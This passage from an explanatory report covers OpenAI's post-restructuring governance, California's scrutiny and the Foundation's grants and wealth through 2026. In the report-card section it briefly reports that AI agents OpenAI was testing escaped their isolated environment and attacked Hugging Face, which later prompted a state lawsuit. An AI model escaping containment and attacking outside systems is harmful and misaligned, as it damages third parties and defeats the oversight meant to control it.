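Musk's lawsuit seeking $134 billion went to trial in the spring of 2026 and made internal OpenAI documents public. On May 6 the coalition announced a new letter to Bonta based on this evidence. Its members claimed that OpenAI's leaders had judged governance structures partly by what they would personally gain, and that nobody had fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. They also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

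The coalition wanted Bonta to get a third-party valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also wanted him to check whether the board structure and OpenAI's adherence to the agreement protected enough against conflicts. These requests were narrower than the petition's, and the coalition no longer insisted on moving the assets to another charity.

Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. The accusation matters legally because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having omitted nothing material. If OpenAI did omit something material, the promise would no longer bind him, and he had expressly reserved all his rights. Undoing a completed restructuring would still be very difficult. The coalition would also need to show that the new evidence was both material and unknown to Bonta's office, which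 had spent a year and a half on its investigation.

Musk lost later that month solely because he had filed his claims too late. The outcome removed a threat to OpenAI's planned share offering but left the coalition's questions about the assets unresolved. Some evidence from the trial favored OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback.

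The week after the verdict, the coalition wrote to Bonta again, this time about OpenAI's contract to buy computing infrastructure from the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever had all invested in Cerebras, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The coalition called the deal self-dealing. It asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office, and to compel the company to produce documents.

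At least two board members, Altman and D'Angelo, have a conflict of interest. That alone does not make the contract improper, since directors without a stake could have approved it on fair terms. The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers transactions between a charity and its own directors. To use it, Bonta would have to show that the section covers a purchase by the for-profit company and applies to a Delaware nonprofit.

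Bonta does not appear to have answered either letter publicly. Fortune reported in July that his office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" of OpenAI in response to a public records request, but the phrase does not indicate what the investigation covers, and the office had already used it in 2024.

### The second director and the report card

In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In a September review, Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and criticized OpenAI for still lacking a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. On September 9 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that role.

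The appointment meets Delaware's condition. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* says that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the PBC's board. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. Even OpenAI's critics have not pressed that reading.

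A year after the agreement, *OpenAI Report Card*, a website almost certainly published by EyesOnOpenAI, graded the company's compliance. The site refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the line it quotes closely matches the coalition's summary of its May 6 letter. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", and that it had removed safety from its mission and dismantled safety teams since the agreement.

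The verdict on control is mostly fair. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors have no seat on the company's board, so the other nine, who do, can outvote them when the interests of the charity and the company conflict. But Bonta accepted this arrangement, so the criticism applies more to his agreement than to OpenAI's compliance with it. The description of Christiano's appointment as a public relations move that met the deadline "just barely" is also overstated, since he joined nearly seven weeks early.

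They also list business ties. Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a partner. These ties are good grounds for asking who approved each deal and who recused themselves, but they do not establish the alleged "pattern of self-dealing."

The safety verdict has more serious problems:

- OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission-statement language, but the agreement protects the mission as worded in the certificate of incorporation, whose central phrase dates from 2020.
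- The writers date the loss of four safety teams to the period after the restructuring, then describe the same closures as spread over roughly two years, which would put the earliest before it.
- They claim that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The text only obliges the PBC to supply resources that the Foundation reasonably requests.

Not For Private Gain was more careful about staffing, writing that there was no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. That concern became more pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier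 warning signs.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On September 30, Bonta told a conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He was talking about AI safety and the Hugging Face attack. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC, alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He also accused the company of stonewalling his subpoenas. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

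Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charitable trust law. He did not ask the court to value the Foundation's assets, move them or change its board. The suit could still cost the Foundation money because it is a defendant. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. A large judgment against the PBC would also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares.

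## What the money should pay for, 2025 to December 2026

The coalition has been much more specific about who should hold OpenAI's charitable wealth than about how it should be spent. Its joint statements mention public benefit only in general terms, and individual leaders have supplied most of the detail. OpenAI also reads the nonprofit's mission broadly, so the two sides are closer on spending than on control. Former OpenAI employees and specialists in nonprofit law are the main advocates of a stricter reading.

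### What coalition members have asked for

In the April 2025 petition, the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners said they wanted the assets to go to charities with the skills and track record to advance OpenAI's existing purposes, which they described as "related to safe and beneficial artificial intelligence". They did not ask for general community grants.

Any evidence of a broader demand is in the coalition's other statements, whose wording would fit almost any charitable program. In January 2025 the coalition asked that the assets be "reserved for public benefit", according to the San Francisco Foundation's press release. In April it asked for their value to go to independent nonprofits "committed to serving the public interest", according to the foundation's release on the petition. By May 2026 it wanted an independent charity that "prioritizes public benefit over commercial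 profits" to control the assets, which it valued at $180 billion or more, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition's requests to Bonta that month concerned valuation and governance, not spending.

Individual leaders have gone further. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation made the clearest call for helping people whom AI harms. He said in the January 2025 release that the money should benefit the public, above all the people most exposed to AI's "systemic inequities and harms". LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that his colleague Judith Bell named children, the economy and the workplace as areas where the OpenAI Foundation needs to watch for harm. But she was explaining her concern about conflicts of interest on its board, not proposing grants.

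There is less evidence that the coalition has demanded spending on economic equity. Several members pursue it in their own work. LatinoProsperity tries to close the Latino wealth gap, and the James Irvine Foundation supports low-income workers. But in its joint statements, the coalition does not ask for OpenAI's money to be spent on these causes.

The health conversions suggest a middle course. The California Endowment, which received part of the Blue Cross money, works to expand access to health care in underserved communities. It serves a broad public but has stayed in the field that produced its wealth. A similar approach to OpenAI's assets would favor, for example, aid to workers who lose their jobs to AI over general funding for housing or schools.

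### Whether the law allows community grants

The petitioners cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 California appellate decision, to challenge OpenAI's removal of its open-source promise. The decision also limits what they could ask the money to pay for.

Queen of Angels was a Catholic charity founded in 1927, mainly to run a hospital. Its articles of incorporation also allowed other medical charity, according to Quimbee's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*. After running into financial trouble, it leased the hospital to an outside operator and wanted to spend its money on clinics. The attorney general argued that using the assets exclusively for outpatient clinics would abandon the charity's primary purpose, according to the opinion on FindLaw. By the petitioners' account, the court ruled that the assets could not fund the clinics. The judges wrote that "the issue is not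 the desirability of the new use".

OpenAI's purpose is much less specific than running a hospital. Since 2020 it has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the purpose clause also mentions support for economic initiatives. Paying to retrain workers displaced by AI fits that wording, as does helping a legal aid office use AI to reach more clients. A grant to a food bank with no connection to AI would be much harder to defend, because the clause describes what AGI should do for humanity and does not cover every way the nonprofit might benefit humanity.

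The share of the money spent on community programs probably matters too. The attorney general in *Queen of Angels* objected to spending everything on clinics, even though the charity's articles allowed other medical work. By that reasoning, the Foundation could fund a modest community program alongside research and safety work, but giving all its wealth to general community funds would be legally risky. This is an inference from one case about a very different charity.

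The petitioners claimed that the original purpose clause still bound the older assets. That clause did not mention economic initiatives, so their claim makes broad spending harder to justify. If Bonta had accepted it, some of the assets would have been less available for the causes Blackwell described. He left the 2020 wording in place, which denied the petitioners a legal win but kept more kinds of community spending possible.

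### The case for a narrower mission

OpenAI's lawyers interpreted the mission broadly in their May 2025 reply to the petition, and much of the work they described is the kind a coalition member might fund. They expected the nonprofit's new resources to support health, education, public services and scientific discovery, and to "help confront structural inequities". They cited existing partnerships with the Hidden Genius Project, which trains young people of color in technology and entrepreneurship, and Mobile Pathways, which uses AI to give asylum seekers legal and employment information.

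The former employees who wrote to Bonta that April disagreed. Their letter's signatories included Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Scott Aaronson, according to Fortune. Not for Private Gain, their open letter, called on Bonta to hold OpenAI to the "plain text" of its articles and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that the true mission was "for AGI to go well for humanity". On that reading, general grants for health care, education and science don't serve the mission, however worthwhile they are. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA took a similar view of the nonprofit's purpose.

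The narrower reading has a good basis in charity law, because under *Queen of Angels* the charter matters more than the merits of a new program. A practical argument for it is that many organizations can fund clinics or job training, but few have both a duty to make AGI go well and billions of dollars to spend on it.

Still, the text does not limit the money to AI safety. AGI could be technically safe and leave most people no better off, which would also fail the mission. Brockman's phrase is broad enough to cover that outcome. The former employees were mainly arguing about who should control OpenAI, so their letter is weaker evidence on how a foundation should divide its grants.

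### The commission and the first grants

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away only $7.5 million in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI, the nonprofit's board told the company to set up a commission to advise on OpenAI's philanthropy and report within 90 days. The members were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the former newspaper editor Monica Lozano, Robert Ross, formerly of the California Endowment, and Jack Oliver, formerly of an anti-poverty campaign. Daniel Zingale, a former state health official, convened it. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the commission had asked all the petitioners for ideas.

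After holding forums across California, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) reported in July and proposed a framework for the nonprofit that OpenAI had "not yet adopted". According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the commission recommended a $50 million community fund, more transparency, closer engagement with affected communities, and a clearer separation between the charitable mission and commercial interests. The recommended separation came close to the coalition's demand for independence.

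That month, OpenAI acted on the easiest recommendation by launching a $50 million fund for community organizations, later called the People-First AI Fund, and said it was "answering the call from the Commission". It has made less progress on the separation, since most directors still sit on both boards. The commission was only advisory and disbanded after reporting, so it could not push OpenAI to do more.

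The main announcements since then overlap, and adding them up would count some of the money twice.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $50 million | First People-First AI Fund |
| October 2025 | $25 billion, no timetable | Health and curing diseases; AI resilience |
| December 2025 | $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits | First grants from the July fund |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over a year | Several programs, including early work toward the $25 billion |
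| Spring 2026 | $9.5 million | Remainder of the July fund |
| May 2026 | $250 million to start | Workers and economies that AI disrupts |
| October 2026 | $50 million to 163 nonprofits | Second People-First AI Fund |

The $25 billion pledge set the Foundation's priorities. One of them, "AI resilience," means ways to minimize AI's risks, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) explained, so the pledge gives those who favor a narrower mission part of what they want. The first community fund equaled 0.2% of the pledge.

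The December grants went to groups working on civic engagement, AI literacy and job training, among other things. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called them a small fraction of the Foundation's roughly $130 billion in equity. The grants averaged about $195,000, and recipients could spend the money as they saw fit.

PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the coalition, was awarded $450,000, more than twice the average grant. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the application was fairly light and that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. He said PICO would stay in the coalition and keep pressing for more grants: "This should only be the beginning." His account is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI was buying silence,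 at least in this case, but it doesn't show whether other groups have held back criticism in the hope of a grant.

Other coalition members were less impressed. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the first round "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". Catherine Bracy of TechEquity called the Foundation a "glorified corporate social responsibility program" and said that spending $50 billion instead of $50 million would not change that. Her complaint is about the company's influence over the money.

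Late in 2025 OpenAI also announced $2 million for research on AI's harms. Some observers welcomed the money, but critics called it "grantwashing". They said small grants could give researchers conflicts of interest and discourage independent work while leaving the largest risks unaddressed. Critics could raise a similar worry about community grants to groups that campaign on AI.

### Larger commitments in 2026

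In March 2026, board chair Bret Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. The health work would start with Alzheimer's disease, public medical data and neglected diseases with high death rates. The resilience program would cover biosecurity, AI's effects on children, and AI model safety, including independent testing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the earlier $25 billion pledge still had no time frame.

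Some of the program matches what coalition leaders had asked for. In October Bell had named children, the economy and the workplace, and the Foundation's plans now included all three. In May the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to research on the labor market, help for workers and communities facing displacement, and new ways to share the economic gains from AI, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026). This is the closest the Foundation has come to funding economic equity, and the amount is five times the size of either community fund. There is no good evidence that the coalition caused this commitment, since Taylor wrote that the Foundation had also consulted unions, economists and small business owners.

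The last $9.5 million of the first community fund went mostly to health groups, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. One was Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven. It had helped eliminate more than $150 million in medical debt and hoped to use AI to reach $1 billion. Its founder, Jared Walker, said reaching that goal would put "real money back into communities for essentials like rent, groceries, and childcare". Nearly 3,000 organizations had applied to the fund's open call, so roughly one in 14 received a grant in the December round.

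The second fund paid for community services, the arts and local journalism, and its grants averaged about $307,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists examples including Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which is testing AI tools to take on clients and serve them in several languages, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which wants to make its concert archive searchable. Recipients may use any company's AI products or none, which addresses the concern that the fund is a way to sell ChatGPT but also weakens its link to the mission. An unrestricted grant to an arts group that decides against AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary philanthropy, and on a strict reading of *Queen of Angels* it would be among the Foundation's grants most open to legal challenge.

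By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. The Foundation therefore seems to have met Taylor's March target in commitments, though much of the money had yet to be paid out. The second community fund is about 5% of that $1 billion.

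### The Foundation's wealth and the payout rule

The Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its first tax filing since the restructuring, which makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports this figure, quoting The New York Times, which obtained the filing. The total consists of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more shares, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same breakdown.

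The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of those holdings. Most large US foundations are private foundations and must distribute about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, the Foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times what it gave. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity, despite its name. Howard said that a foundation of this size with no duty to distribute its resources "deserves everyone's attention".

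The comparison for 2025 is harsh because the nonprofit began that year with only about $14 million on hand and didn't receive ordinary shares until the restructuring in late October. The 2026 comparison is fairer. Commitments of $1 billion equal about 0.6% of the year-end holdings, far more than in 2025 but only about an eighth of a 5% payout.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the Foundation would find it harder to raise 5% of its wealth in cash than a foundation holding listed stocks and bonds, which could do so within days. The shares' value is an estimate based largely on what investors have paid for small portions of the company, and a seller of billions of dollars' worth might have to accept less. The share rights are even harder to turn into cash, because the Foundation would first have to convert them into shares and then find a buyer.

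These difficulties justify some delay, but they do not explain the whole gap. Raising $8.4 billion would mean selling about 6% of the Foundation's equity, which would reduce its 26% stake in the company by around one and a half percentage points. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that the nonprofit would have access to the company's "liquidity", and that its charitable funding would be "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". The $1 billion in commitments is about 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, which EconoTimes reported was running at about $50 billion in November 2026. Whether that is commensurate depends partly on profits, and the lawyers set no percentage.

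### Whether to sell shares

Selling shares would also meet the coalition's call for the Foundation to diversify. The Foundation would not lose control of the company by selling, and could do so "at any time", as Fortune noted.

Waiting to sell shares has paid off so far. If the September 2026 estimate of close to $200 billion for the stake is comparable with the figure in the tax filing, shares worth $8.4 billion at the end of 2025 had gained about $1.7 billion nine months later, more than the Foundation committed to grants in 2026.

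But past gains are a poor reason to keep nearly everything in one company. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's revenue had not grown in two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below internal projections. A fall in the share price would shrink the Foundation's assets just when a troubled AI industry might be laying off the workers the Foundation has promised to help. Selling shares gradually would limit that risk and still leave the Foundation with most of any future gain. A stock market listing would make selling easier, though the price could fall before the Foundation had sold much.
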